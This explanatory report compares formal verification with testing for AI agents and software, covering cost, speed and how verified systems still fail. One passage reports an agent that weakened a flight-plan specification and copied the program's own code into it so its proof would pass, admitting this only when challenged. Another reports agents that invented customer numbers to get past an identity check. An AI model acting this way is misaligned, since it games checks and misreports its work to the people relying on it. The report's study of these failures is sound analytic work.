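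Verification time can vary widely from picture to picture, even when the network and the permitted change stay the same. Ladner and colleagues describe a benchmark that sorts robustness tasks by how long α,β-CROWN took on them. For each of the benchmark's six networks, α,β-CROWN settled some pictures in less than 10 seconds and failed to settle others within 1,000 seconds.

Verification time also depends on the size of both the model and the rule it is checked against. Dantas and colleagues consider checking a model of an agent's plan against a rule about the order of events, such as "approval comes before payment". The time this takes grows in proportion to the size of the model but, in the worst case, exponentially with the length of the rule. The systems they found handle plans of 5 to 30 actions. Adding agents that act at the same time makes checking slower, because their possible states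 multiply. Three agents with 100 states each have a million joint states.

### The 15-millisecond claim

*Emergent Formal Verification* (Untila, 2026) describes substrate-guard, a program that uses the constraint solver Z3 to check five kinds of AI output. The paper reports an unusually short median time, below 15 milliseconds per item, and 100 per cent accuracy on 135 cases.

| Kind of output | Cases | Average time |
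|---|---|---|
| Python functions | 50 | 70 ms |
| Definitions of tools for agents | 18 | 15 ms |
| Shell commands | 20 | under 1 ms |
| Short sequences of processor instructions | 21 | 5 ms |
| Step-by-step mathematical reasoning | 26 | 30 ms |

The average over all 135 cases is about 35 milliseconds. A median below 15 is still possible, since a median does not depend on how slow the slower half is, but the paper lists no individual times. The median of the five averages is 15, which may be the source of the figure. Untila names no hardware or time limit and does not say whether the times include translating an item into Z3's language. They exclude the time spent writing the specifications.

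For shell commands, the program first compares the text with ten groups of dangerous patterns. Z3 then only confirms that none of the ten matched, which an ordinary filter could also do. A destructive command that matches no pattern counts as safe. The time of under a millisecond therefore measures filtering rather than a proof about what the command does.

Untila also developed the program being evaluated, and the paper names no outside source for the cases. The cases include typical programming errors, such as swapped branches and off-by-one counts. The checker for Python does not support loops, text, lists or calls to other programs, and most real programs use at least one of these. By the 3/n rule, 135 correct verdicts would put the error rate below about 2.2 per cent, but only for cases drawn at random from the same source. Untila acknowledges that the accuracy may not hold for other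 inputs and that verification time grows exponentially with the formula's complexity.

Some of the results are still impressive for their size. A common shortcut for computing absolute values fails for one of the 2^32 possible inputs, −2,147,483,648, because the correct answer is one more than the largest number the format can hold. Z3 found this error in less than 15 milliseconds. Ten thousand random tests would have had about a 1 in 430,000 chance of finding it, although an experienced tester might well try that number first. Z3 also proved that certain pairs of instruction sequences give the same result for every input. Proofs about such short sequences could quite plausibly take a few milliseconds, but that is little evidence of how long it would take to verify the code that agents usually write.

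### The overhead of checks at run time

Dantas and colleagues compared six systems that check or restrict an agent's actions. Only AgentSpec had a figure for the time it adds, the milliseconds per rule mentioned above. None of the 38 studies reported the time added to a whole task.

The time per task could be very different from the time per check, which doesn't include the delay after an action is blocked. When a check blocks an action, the agent has to call the language model again to generate another. That can take several seconds, and the new action may be blocked too.

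Checks can also stop an agent from finishing its task. The survey describes an experiment that tested two open-weight models on τ-Bench, a benchmark of customer service tasks with rules the agent must follow. The checks blocked up to 94 per cent of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5 per cent of tasks both safely and correctly. Some agents invented customer numbers to get past the identity check, were blocked, and invented more. The researchers call the loss of completed tasks the *verifier tax*. The two figures don't show how large the tax is, since small models may also fail many of these tasks without checks.

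Dantas and colleagues rate the evidence for the verifier tax "Very Low", the lowest of their four levels, which means the true figure is likely to differ substantially from the reported one. The evidence comes from a single study in one domain, which gave no confidence interval and has not been replicated. Results on other benchmarks are broadly similar. On one, the best agent completed fewer than 40 per cent of tasks while respecting all safety constraints, even though nothing was actively blocking its actions.

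The design of the check seems to matter a lot. Agent-C steers the model towards a permitted action while the model is still writing its request, instead of only blocking the finished request. With GPT-5, compliance with the rules rose from 83.7 to 100 per cent, and task success from 66.1 to 70.6 per cent. Dantas and colleagues rate the evidence for full compliance "Very Low" as well. Their survey omits eleven relevant studies that they found when they repeated the search, so better measurements of latency may exist.

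### Comparing a proof with tests

Suppose the shop wants to know whether testing or proving is faster for its refund rule. With invented but plausible numbers, a fair report might look like this:

| | Testing | Proof |
|---|---|---|
| Property | no unapproved refund above 100 euros | the same |
| Scope | the whole assistant, with typical messages | the payment software, with any message |
| Preparation | 1 working day for messages and a test oracle | 4 working days for the formal model and specification |
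| Running time | 10,000 tests in 5.6 hours | 1 second |
| Unsettled | 40 tests with a lost connection | 1 of 12 ways to issue a refund |
| Result | no failures in 9,960 completed tests | holds for 11 of the 12 ways |

The proof ran 20,000 times faster than the tests, but with preparation included it took more than twice as long. The comparison also depends on how often the payment software changes, because after a small change the shop may need only one more second for the proof but another 5.6 hours for the tests.

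The unsettled cases could change both results. If the testers ignore the 40 lost connections, they get an upper limit of about 0.03 per cent on the failure rate. If all 40 were failures, the rate in the sample was 0.4 per cent, more than ten times as high. For the proof, the verifier settled 92 per cent of the cases, but the shop has not yet proved its rule if even one way to issue a refund is unsettled.

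The two results also differ in strength. The tests only put an upper limit on a failure rate, while the proof rules out every failure in the 11 settled ways if the formal model is right. A runtime monitor would give a third kind of result. It checks the real system, but *Science of Safe AI* points out that it often cannot determine the right answer while the system is running.

One way to compare such results is to calculate how long the weaker method would need to reach a stated guarantee. At the speed in the table, testing for a limit of one failure in 1,000 refund requests would take less than two hours, while testing for a limit of one in a billion would take about 190 years on a single copy of the assistant.

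## What do proofs and tests cost?

Until recently, most of the money spent on a proof paid for people's time. The best-documented example is seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system that controls what all other programs can do. Klein and colleagues (2009) announced the proof and described a kernel with 8,700 lines of C code and 600 lines of assembly code. They proved that the C code always behaves as an abstract specification of the kernel prescribes, which implies, among other things, that the kernel never crashes.

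### Costs before AI

According to Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, the proof covers 7,500 of the lines of C and leaves out the assembly code and the code that starts the machine. The researchers wrote about 200,000 lines of proof by hand, or 27 for each verified line of C. The project took about 25 person-years, which Heiser (2009), one of its leaders, divides up in a talk:

| Work | Effort |
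|---|---|
| Designing the kernel, with a prototype in another language | 2 person-years |
| Writing the first version in C | 2 weeks |
| Debugging and testing | 2 months |
| Proving the kernel correct | 12 person-years |
| Building the formal frameworks for the proof | 10 person-years |

Other accounts give lower figures, mostly because they include less of the work. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, uses 20 person-years for the proof, which is about half a working day per line of C. Lin (2026), in *Paper Notes*, gives 11 person-years for the part of the proof specific to seL4. Some press reports also confuse person-years with calendar years. Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* says the kernel took twenty years to prove, but ten people can do twenty person-years of work in two years.

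Heiser estimated that verifying a second kernel of this kind would take 6 person-years, while building one with traditional engineering and no proof takes 4 to 6. Much of the original effort therefore went into methods and tools that others could reuse.

Heiser also compared the verification project's $6 million cost with $87 million for a demanding security certificate, Common Criteria EAL6. The second figure is exactly $10,000 for each of the 8,700 lines, so it looks like a rule of thumb, not an actual bill. Heiser later cited a lower figure in *verified software can and will be cheaper than buggy stuff*, on the blog microkerneldude (2016). The company Green Hills had estimated about $1,000 per line for its own high-assurance microkernel, including certification. At that price, a kernel the size of seL4 would cost $8.7 million, and the proof's cost advantage would be much smaller than the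 talk suggested.

The other landmark is CompCert, a C compiler with a proof that the programs it produces behave like the source code. *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025), a post from the developers of Dafny, a programming language for verified software, reports that CompCert's proofs have eight times as many lines as the compiler. Tom's Hardware reports that CompCert took six years, which probably again means person-years. *Formally verifying industry cryptography* (2022) reports that verifying a few thousand lines of highly optimised cryptographic code usually took months.

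Verification of the seL4 kernel uncovered about 460 problems, while testing uncovered 16. The testing lasted two months and the verification took years, so these counts don't show that proof finds bugs with less effort. Only 160 of the 460 problems were in the C code. About 150 were in the design and another 150 were in the specification, so a large part of the work was finding out what the kernel should do.

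### Turning fuzz tests into proofs

Language models are well suited to writing proofs because the proof checker rejects any that are wrong. Kleppmann points out that it doesn't matter if the model invents nonsense, since it then has to try again. Failed attempts still cost money for computing, but no expert has to read them.

Anthropic and the verification company Theorem collaborated on the largest project of this kind so far, described in Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026). It covers 123 open-source libraries, collections of code that other programs use for tasks such as unpacking files or reading images. Smith (2026) reports in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source* that the libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project for fuzzing open-source software. A fuzzer runs a program on huge numbers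 of automatically generated inputs and records the ones that make it crash.

To fuzz a library, somebody has to write a short program that passes arbitrary data to one of its entry points, the functions that other programs call. Anthropic's model Claude turned existing tests of this kind into formal specifications. According to РБК-Украина's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*, a Ukrainian news report, it then wrote proofs that 239 entry points don't cause crashes under stated conditions. The proofs concern the compiled machine code, and the proof checker Rocq confirmed them. When Claude found a bug, it fixed the code and proved the new version.

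РБК-Украина describes several bugs that the usual tests had missed for years. One, in an image decoder, appeared only with about 64 megabytes of input and more than 2 gigabytes of memory. Fuzzers usually keep inputs small so that they can try more of them, which makes such a bug hard to find. In another library, a counter could drop below zero during decompression and make the program write outside its permitted memory. Other bugs included an out-of-range read that depended on the order of operations on files, and a vulnerability in libexpat, a popular program for reading XML documents.

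The 180 million lines of proof average about 750,000 per entry point, nearly four times the length of the entire seL4 proof. *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) puts the project at a billion lines, perhaps because it counts differently. But the seL4 proof shows that the kernel follows its specification, while most of these proofs concern crashes. A decompression library could return the wrong file every time and still satisfy a specification that only rules out crashes. The number of lines is therefore no guide to what a proof is worth, and now that people no longer write the lines, it's also a poor guide to cost.

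РБК-Украина doesn't give a price for the computing, but reports that Anthropic expects better models and reused proofs to make verification much cheaper. The counts of libraries, entry points and bugs come from the developers. The results apply only to programs that are single-threaded, meaning they do one thing at a time, and that contain all the libraries they need. The programs run on RISC-V processors in a mathematical model of Linux. Most servers use x86 processors, whose instructions are harder to model.

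*Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents what the two companies believe is the first proof about a complete x86 program under Linux. Because the proof is about machine code, nobody has to trust the compiler.

### Signal in four weeks

In November 2026, Google DeepMind published a proof about libsignal, the library that encrypts messages in the Signal app. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes how people and AI agents divided the work. Human experts guided an agent that wrote the specifications in Lean. Other agents then searched for proofs on their own, and the system accepted a proof only if Lean's checker confirmed it against the approved specification.

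The proof is about 6.5 million lines long. Tom's Hardware reports that 1.2 million lines concern the protocol itself and 5.3 million connect it to the machine code. The proof depends on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust, which contain the specifications and a description of how the processor's instructions work. The proven properties include forward secrecy, which means that an attacker who steals today's keys can't read older messages.

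According to ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026), the verification took four weeks, and agents flagged 1 per cent of the codebase for people to review. If all nine authors worked on it full time, that would be about 0.7 person-years. This estimate leaves out computing and any earlier work on the framework. UA.News' *Google DeepMind formally verifies part of Signal protocol* reports that DeepMind did not disclose the cost, and that the Signal Foundation's earlier verification of parts of the code made the analysis faster.

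DeepMind has published the proofs, so anyone can rerun the checker on them. Outsiders can't check the four-week figure this way, and it is the one that matters for cost.

The researchers found no new vulnerabilities. To test the method, they put two old bugs back into a copy of the code, and in both cases the system proved that the altered version was insecure. Libnanews' *Signal* notes that the proofs don't cover the whole app and assume the basic cryptographic components work.

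According to Inc. Russia, a researcher named Sun and colleagues built a tool that completed a smaller verification project on the same protocol, Signal, in half a day for less than $500. A similar task had taken three specialists five months. At an assumed $200,000 per person-year, their time would have cost $250,000, or 500 times as much. This comparison overstates the savings if the specialists also had to work out what to prove and the tool could start from their answer. It also leaves out the cost of building the tool.

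### One person with five agents

*AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (Hickey, 2026) is a case study of what verification takes without a large company's resources. Hickey worked alone for five weeks with consumer AI subscriptions, directing five long-running agents that produced a compiler, a small program for running several tasks at once, and a chip design with a RISC-V processor. Hickey never read a proof, and spent the time deciding what to prove and how to design the parts. The software and hardware work took seven days of the five weeks.

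Hickey states openly that Lean checked the compiler and only some of the circuits, and that other programs had to check whether the files sent for manufacture matched the design. The phrase "from application to silicon" therefore doesn't describe a single proof covering everything. Hickey also reports that in the version submitted on 10 August, 288 of the chip's 902 one-bit memory cells (32 per cent) came from designs that Lean had checked, and that the agents had written the hardware code for the other 614 themselves.

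Hickey also reports that no incorrect proof entered the record, but Lean's checker guarantees this almost by definition. The log of other errors is more informative. Its numbering reached 256 in two weeks of mathematical work, and it includes measurements quoted beyond their scope and statements that did not mean what was intended. A person or a program had to catch each of these errors, which adds to the otherwise small effort of producing the proofs.

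All the figures are Hickey's own, although the records behind them are published. Hickey is also a formal methods specialist with decades of experience and doesn't claim that others would get the same results. A programmer who can't tell whether a Lean statement expresses the intended property would probably need to hire someone who can.

### Why this helps with agent frameworks but not with judgement

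Agent frameworks are conventional software, like libraries, kernels and compilers, so the same methods should work on them. There is already some evidence of this. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, report that Boris Cherny of Anthropic had a model describe the Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents, in formal languages. A couple of short prompts led to 16 proposed changes that fixed bugs and race conditions, which are faults that depend on which of two simultaneous operations finishes first. Tolmach and Klaus, whose company sells verification, welcome this as a way to find bugs but point out that it doesn't show whether the code is correct. Anthropic's library proofs don't cover race conditions, since they concern single-threaded programs, which run only one operation at a time. Agents often wait for several tools at once, so frameworks may be harder to verify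 than those libraries.

None of these projects proved anything about a trained model's decisions. Cheaper proofs don't help where there is no specification, so the shop from the earlier examples would still have to pay to test whether its assistant can tell which complaints are justified.

### What one test costs

The price of testing an agent depends on how much text the model reads and writes. An agent usually rereads the whole conversation at every step, so the price grows faster than the number of steps. Suppose, for illustration, that each step adds 2,000 tokens and the provider charges $3 per million tokens read. The model then reads 110,000 tokens in a 10-step task, which costs 33 cents. A 20-step task takes 420,000 tokens and costs $1.26, and a 50-step task takes about 2.6 million tokens and costs $7.65. Providers often charge less for text the model has read before.

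Judging the result also costs money. A script that reads the payment log costs almost nothing. A person who earns $60 an hour and needs two minutes per conversation adds $2 to each run, which is more than the model costs in the 20-step task.

Repeated runs then multiply the price. At $1 per run, a plan like Qin and colleagues', with 100 runs for each of 256 combinations, would cost $25,600. The company would have to pay again after replacing the model.

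### The break-even point

A simple model shows when a proof becomes cheaper than tests. Let N be the number of combinations, r the number of runs for each and c the price of a run. Testing then costs N × r × c. A proof costs S for the specification and P for finding the proof, both paid once, plus a small amount k to check that each combination meets the proof's conditions. The two costs are equal when

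N = (S + P) / (r × c − k).

Suppose, for illustration, that the specification and proof together cost $200,000 (roughly one person-year), each combination gets 300 test runs at $1 each, and k is close to zero. The proof is then cheaper than testing if there are at least 667 combinations. A company with 50 tools has 1,225 pairs, which would cost $367,500 to test. Testing all 19,600 sets of three would cost $5.9 million, while the cost of the proof would hardly change.

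The break-even point is very sensitive to the inputs:

| Assumptions | Proof is cheaper from |
|---|---|
| as above | 667 combinations |
| 30 runs per combination instead of 300 | 6,667 |
| 3,000 runs per combination | 67 |
| 10 cents per run | 6,667 |
| $3 per run, because a person judges the result | 223 |
| $50,000 for the specification and $5,000 for the proof | 184 |

In the last row, AI has made the proof very cheap, but the company still has to pay for the specification, so even a free proof would lower the break-even point only to 167 combinations. AI can also make tests cheaper. If the price of a run fell by 90 per cent while the cost of a proof stayed the same, testing would remain cheaper for many more combinations.

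The model compares the prices of proof and testing, but the two don't give the same assurance. After 300 runs without a failure, a pair of tools could still have a failure rate of about 1 per cent, which would mean 100 failures a month if the agent uses the pair 10,000 times. If every pair failed once in 100 runs on average, about 60 of the 1,225 pairs would still pass all 300 tests. To be 95 per cent confident that no pair has a failure rate above 1 per cent, the company would need about 1,000 runs per pair, which would cost $1.2 million in total.

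The proof covers only its specification, which here is the refund rule. The shop may still need to test whether the assistant understands complaints and answers politely. If so, it can check the refund rule in the same test conversations for almost no extra money. The proof then saves little on testing, and the shop would have to justify it by the stronger guarantee.

Testing costs much less when the company doesn't need to know about each combination separately. Nine carefully chosen arrangements include every pair among 50 tools, so 300 runs of each would cost $2,700. But the company would learn little from these runs about pairs of tools that are connected but that the agent doesn't use. If the company wants to know only the average failure rate over all combinations, 300 runs on randomly chosen ones are enough to set a limit of 1 per cent on it, and they cost $300.

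However, a proof attempt can fail. Suppose an attempt costs $200,000 and has an 80 per cent chance of finding a proof, and that after a failure the company has to run all the tests as well. Attempting the proof is then cheaper on average only if there are at least 834 combinations to test, instead of 667. A failed attempt may still reveal bugs, as the proof work on seL4 did, but tests always produce some evidence, even if the budget runs out halfway.

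### Paying again after every change

The calculation so far assumes that nothing changes, which is unrealistic for AI systems. Suppose the company replaces its language model every month and then retests all combinations. At 300 runs per combination and $1 per run, testing one combination costs $3,600 a year. If the proof treats the model as a source of arbitrary text, it remains valid when the model is replaced, and the company saves money by using the proof if there are at least 56 combinations.

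Changes to the agent framework have the opposite effect. If engineers change it every week and each new proof costs $5,000, the new proofs add $260,000 a year to the original $200,000. This raises the break-even point from 56 to 128 combinations. Daily changes at the same price per proof would raise it to over 500. These figures assume that framework changes don't require new tests, but they often do.

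Long-lived proofs have always required such maintenance. Inc. Russia reports that Apple verified a cryptographic library but has to be conservative about updating it because the audits take so long. A company in that position may put off useful improvements, and the loss won't appear in its verification expenses.

AI should help here, since Claude repaired libraries and proved the repaired versions. Nobody knows yet whether this will stay cheap over years of updates, because the projects date from 2026. Proofs about machine code may also need redoing more often, because a new compiler version can produce different instructions from the same source code, and the old proof doesn't cover them.

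### Has the specification become the main cost?

Kleppmann predicted in December 2025 that writing the specification would become the hard part once AI wrote the proofs. Consistent with this prediction, Tom's Hardware quotes the DeepMind researchers as saying that most of their effort went into specifications and that "once proofs become cheap, the hard question is what to prove". Tolmach and Klaus also see specification as the bottleneck, though both they and the DeepMind researchers have verification work to promote. In the New York Times article *Cyber Defence*, Metz describes startups that hope to verify in hours or days what takes experts years, but adds that someone must first define how the application should behave.

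This is strong evidence about people's time. In the seL4 project, Heiser attributes 22 of the 25 person-years to the proof and its frameworks. For Signal, agents wrote the proofs, and the experts reviewed every specification. The evidence about total cost is weaker because DeepMind has not disclosed what it paid for computing. The search for 6.5 million lines of proof may have cost more than the experts did.

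Anthropic's project avoided much of the specification work by starting from fuzz tests that programmers had already written, but this limits the proofs to what the tests were checking. Most companies could do the same with some of their own tests. For example, the shop's test for unapproved refunds already contains a rule that a model could generalise from one coat to every order. The approach would not work for a test in which a person decides whether an answer was polite, because there is no such rule to generalise.

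The trusted descriptions of processors and operating systems are easier to share. Every proof about programs for a processor can use the same good description of it, so each new project has to write only its own rules. A shared library won't include the shop's refund policy, so somebody at the shop has to decide, for example, whether three refunds of 90 euros on the same order need approval.

June Andronick and Gerwin Klein, who worked on seL4 and now run the verification company Proofcraft, warn in Inc. Russia that leaving that decision to AI as well, by automating specifications, can give developers a false sense of security. A model can write a plausible refund rule for S in seconds, but if the rule missed the three smaller refunds, the proof checker would accept a proof of the wrong rule and the company would lose money in refunds.

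## How can a verified system still fail?

A system with a valid proof can fail because its refund rule is wrong, or because the proof assumes a processor that works differently from the one in the machine. A proof's *trusted base* is everything that must be right for the proof to apply to the real system. It includes the specification, the formal model, the proof checker, the compiler, the hardware and usually some ordinary code around the verified part. Engineers have found faults in all of these.

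### The compiler and the surrounding code

Many proofs are about source code, which a compiler then translates into machine instructions. For *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) tested compilers with Csmith, a program that generates random valid C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers and compared the outputs of the compiled versions. If the outputs differed, at least one compiler was wrong. In three years they reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently translated others into wrong code, so a proof about source code could fail to hold for the program that ran.

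CompCert, the compiler with a correctness proof, did much better. Csmith found wrong translations in it, but they came from the front end, which prepares the C code for the verified stages and had no proof at the time. Another fault was in the formal model of the PowerPC processor. One instruction can hold a number between −32,768 and 32,767, but the model left out this limit, and CompCert produced the instruction with −44,432. The next program in the chain rejected it, so nobody got a wrong program. *A Clever Way to Find Compiler Bugs* (2019) quotes the researchers' conclusion that CompCert had none of the bugs they had found in the optimising stages of all the other compilers, and that by early 2011 about six years of processor time on testing had found no wrong translation in its development version.

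In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three verified systems in which several computers work together. They found 16 bugs through code review and testing, some of which crashed servers or returned wrong results to clients. Eleven were in the code that connects the verified part to the operating system and network, three were in specifications, and two were in the verification tools. The researchers found no bugs in the verified protocols.

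A specification may require too little. The lecture notes in MIT's *Study of correctness of verified systems* give the example of a specification that doesn't require a server to carry out each request at most once. Suppose a client asks a bank's server to add 10 euros, gets no reply and sends the request again. A server that adds 20 euros would still satisfy the specification.

Agent frameworks consist largely of connections to tools, databases and model providers. If someone verified a framework's core, most of the remaining bugs would probably be in those connections.

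### The processor and the proof checker

A proof about a program that divides numbers assumes that the chip divides correctly, so a verified program can still give wrong answers on a faulty chip. In 1994 the mathematician Thomas Nicely reported that Intel's Pentium processor sometimes divided incorrectly. The cause was missing entries in a table on the chip. Dividing 4,195,835 by 3,145,727, for example, gave 1.33374 instead of 1.33382. By a common estimate, the fault affected one in 9 billion random divisions, so testers would have needed about 27 billion for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once.

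Proof checkers are much smaller than processors, but they have bugs too. Sozeau and colleagues wrote in 2020 that people had found an average of one critical bug a year in Coq, the proof checker now called Rocq, and some of these bugs made it possible to prove false statements. An honest mathematician is unlikely to run into such a bug by accident, but the risk seems higher for an AI system that makes millions of attempts and keeps whatever the checker accepts. Running the finished proof through a second checker, written by other people, is a precaution that takes little extra work.

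### Networks that are robust only on paper

Most proofs about neural networks treat every value as a real number with unlimited digits, but networks run in floating point. Suppose a network with one input x calculates

y = ReLU(x + 16,777,216) − 16,777,216,

and its developers want y to be positive whenever x is between 0.1 and 0.9. In exact arithmetic the sum is positive, so ReLU leaves it alone, and y equals x. The property holds for every permitted input. But the common 32-bit format can't store any number between 16,777,216 and 16,777,218. The sum therefore rounds back to 16,777,216, and y is 0 every time. The developers have a valid proof of a property that fails on every input, and a single test would have told them so.

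In ordinary trained networks, rounding errors are tiny and matter only when an answer is already close to changing, but Kai Jia and Martin Rinard showed that an attacker can exploit them. They adjusted pictures until a verifier could only just prove that no permitted change would alter the network's answer. Then they searched near the edge of the permitted region and found changed pictures that the running network got wrong. Random tests would almost never find such pictures. They also built networks to make another verifier produce false proofs.

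A verifier that allows for rounding in its own calculations can still be wrong about the running network. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity pointed out in 2025 that such a verifier gives limits for the exact result, while the running network returns a rounded one. The rounded result depends on the number format and on the order in which the chip adds numbers. They misled every verifier they tested by building networks that detect these details and change their behaviour accordingly. A network that uses only whole numbers, like Solberg's versions for proofs of inference, avoids this problem as long as no value becomes too large for its format.

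Verifiers can also contain plain programming errors. These are hard to notice on difficult questions, because when only one tool claims a proof, there is no known answer to check it against. SoundnessBench addresses this with networks trained to have a known counterexample that standard attacks fail to find. Any verifier that "proves" the property for such a network has a bug, and the benchmark exposed bugs in leading verifiers. As with any test, passing it does not prove that a verifier is sound. If a verifier wrote out its proof for a small independent program to check, users would not have to trust the verifier as much, but the proof would still be about exact arithmetic unless the formal model included rounding.

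### Proved but useless

*The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a statement of research priorities in AI safety, distinguishes verification from validation. Verification means showing that a system meets its specification, and validation means making sure that the specification and the finished system meet the needs of users, developers or society. A proof checker helps only with verification.

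Sorting a list of numbers shows how far apart the two can be. As with the shop's invoices, an empty list passes if the specification requires only that the output be in order, and one more requirement may not be enough. Each row of the table adds a requirement to the ones above it and gives a wrong program that still has a valid proof:

| Added requirement | Wrong program that satisfies everything so far | Its output for 3, 1, 3 |
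|---|---|---|
| The output is in order | returns an empty list | (empty) |
| It is as long as the input | returns only zeros | 0, 0, 0 |
| It contains the same values as the input | sorts the different values, then fills up with copies of the smallest | 1, 1, 3 |
| It contains each value as often as the input does | none | 1, 3, 3 |

Only the complete set of requirements guarantees that the program sorts. Few people would prove the first version by mistake with a task as familiar as sorting, but the same gap is easy to miss in a less familiar program. The shop's rule that "every refund above 100 euros has an earlier approval" has this gap, because payment software that never issues a refund satisfies it. The shop also needs a property requiring approved refunds to reach the customer.

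The wrong programs in the table are *mutants*, versions of a program with deliberate faults. To check a specification by mutation, engineers try to prove that each mutant meets it. If a proof succeeds and the fault matters, the specification is too weak. Google DeepMind researchers did something similar when they put two old bugs back into Signal's code and confirmed that the altered versions no longer met the specification. But mutation reveals a weakness only if a person or program has inserted a fault that exposes it.

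A specification can also fail because no case can meet all its assumptions. Anything follows from such assumptions, so a theorem about "every refund that is both above 100 euros and below 50" is true whatever it claims. Giving the checker one example that meets all the assumptions rules this out. If nobody can find an example, the theorem may not apply to any case.

### When AI writes the specification

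Language models make both kinds of mistake. Tolmach and Klaus describe an example from FaithformBench, a benchmark by Cornish and colleagues for programs that translate mathematics into formal statements. The input was a deliberately wrong step: if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51. The right answer is 45, because adding 2 to the exponent multiplies the result by 9. The translation was almost literal, but it declared x a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, so the assumption was impossible and the wrong conclusion became provable. All the specially trained translators in the study silently corrected errors in this way, and those best at translating correct statements did it most.

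Tolmach and Klaus also cite an agent that translated graduate-level mathematics into Lean. Lean accepted 89.5 per cent of the agent's statements as well formed, but only 60.5 per cent had the right meaning. If all the correct statements were among those accepted, about a third of the accepted ones were wrong. Assuming independent errors, a specification with ten accepted statements would then be entirely correct only about 2 per cent of the time. In another study, language models judging program specifications missed a quarter of the faulty ones. If judges did equally well on the Lean statements and never rejected a correct one, the chance of getting all ten right would rise to about a third.

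The formal model can be wrong as well. SysMoBench tests how well language models can describe real software in TLA+, a language for modelling systems with many simultaneous events. For Etcd, a database that keeps copies of its data on several servers and uses the Raft protocol to keep them in agreement, Claude essentially reproduced the model from the appendix of the original Raft paper. It passed every automatic check but had little to do with Etcd's code. In a model of ZooKeeper, a similar system, a server that changed its vote in an election also kept its old vote, whereas the real code overwrites it. According to Tolmach and Klaus, the leading language models scored close to 100 per cent for syntax but only about 46 per cent for agreement with the code.

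Even a good model of a protocol leaves a lot out. *Finding bugs in Raft implementations*, by the testing company Antithesis, points out that formal specifications are rarely complete, and that code is only as reliable as its programmers' assumptions. Antithesis has a commercial interest in this claim because it sells a way to find the resulting bugs, but Fonseca and colleagues found much the same in systems with formally verified code.

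An agent that gets credit for every finished proof has a reason to weaken the statement it has to prove, which is often easier than fixing the program. In 2026 a programmer saw agents do this while using them to verify a fix for the fault that disrupted British air traffic control in 2023. A flight plan containing two waypoints with the same name, some 4,000 nautical miles apart, had triggered the fault. The corrected program had to find the shortest continuous part of a route that included every section inside the UK.

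One specification the agent wrote required only that every British waypoint in the plan also appear in the extract. On the route A B C D B C E, with B and C in the UK, the extract "B C" meets this requirement, even though the aircraft enters the UK twice and the correct extract is "B C D B C". The agent later copied part of the program's own procedure into the specification so that the proof would succeed, and admitted this when the programmer complained.

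What helped was to restate the problem in algebraic terms. Flight plans became pieces that can be joined end to end, and an extract became a piece for which

whole plan = part before + extract + part after.

This determines both where the extract is and what it contains. The new specification was short enough for a person to judge, and the agent then did most of the proofs. This is one person's experience with one program, but it suggests that algebra can make a specification easier to review and to prove.

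The simplest of the other defences is to stop the agent that writes the proof from editing the specification. People can also have two agents write the specification separately and try to prove the versions equivalent, although two similar models may share a misunderstanding. For formal models, Tolmach and Klaus recommend automatic translation by fixed rules, because correcting a faulty rule corrects every translation that uses it. A check that takes less work is to run the model and the program on the same generated inputs and compare the results, as McCann did.

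A person has to read the specification and recognise what is missing. In *Safeguarded AI*, a research plan for the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), Ammann expects that as AI takes over the proofs, trust will depend mainly on the specifications and assumptions. She wants tools that show reviewers edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions. For specifications as long as Signal's, these tools would have to save reviewers a lot of work.

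### Can a proof cover the physical world?

The most ambitious plan for verifying AI tries to extend the formal model to the system's surroundings. In 2024 David Dalrymple and colleagues, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, called this approach *Guaranteed Safe AI*. It has three components:

- A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect the world.
- A *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable.
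- A *verifier* produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

Suppose an AI system sets the output of a country's power stations. The world model describes how demand, weather and power lines behave. The specification requires the probability of an overload in the next hour to stay below one in a million. Before each change, the verifier calculates an upper bound on that probability, and if the bound is too high, a simple backup controller takes over. The AI system can be opaque because the verifier checks only the changes it proposes.

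Critics argue that no physically deployed system today has a formal guarantee of safety. Cars, drones and machines that make DNA all lack one, although it would be worth a great deal of money. Engineers used formal verification on software for NASA's Perseverance rover, but nobody proved that the rover would land safely on Mars. Roughly half of all Mars missions have failed. If software caused a fifth of those failures, perfect software would have reduced the failure rate only from 50 to 40 per cent.

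The critics consider most of the serious dangers from AI too complex to model. Proving that a new DNA sequence is harmless would require predicting its effects on a human body over years. In 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, while a human body has some 36 trillion cells. Even a perfect model would need detailed data about its starting point, such as the state of a particular person's body. A buyer who received a proof about a DNA machine would still have to check whether the machine matched the one described in the proof. Ammann accepts this last point for verified products in general and lists it among the programme's open problems.

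Defenders say the critics have picked the hardest possible specifications. Dalrymple and colleagues' examples include a machine that can't make certain known pathogens and a chip that works only in permitted places. Comparing a DNA sequence with a list doesn't require simulating a body, so a proof is much more feasible. But the proof covers only the sequences on the list, and a dangerous one that is missing would pass.

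A second defence is that a world model need not be exact. It has to include everything that can happen, but it may also include things that can't. The formal model of the shop's payment software does this by allowing the chatbot to write any text at all. A model of a power grid could allow any demand within a wide range, but the range is hard to choose. If it is too narrow, actual demand may fall outside it, and if it is too wide, no plan can be proved safe. Ammann's plan includes monitors that check whether new observations still fit the model, which would catch some of these errors in time to switch to the backup.

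Other defenders of verification are concerned about attackers. Tests of typical use offer little protection against them, and these defenders expect AI to soon let far more people search for weaknesses. This is a good argument for proving as much as possible about software, but the physical world remains just as hard to model.

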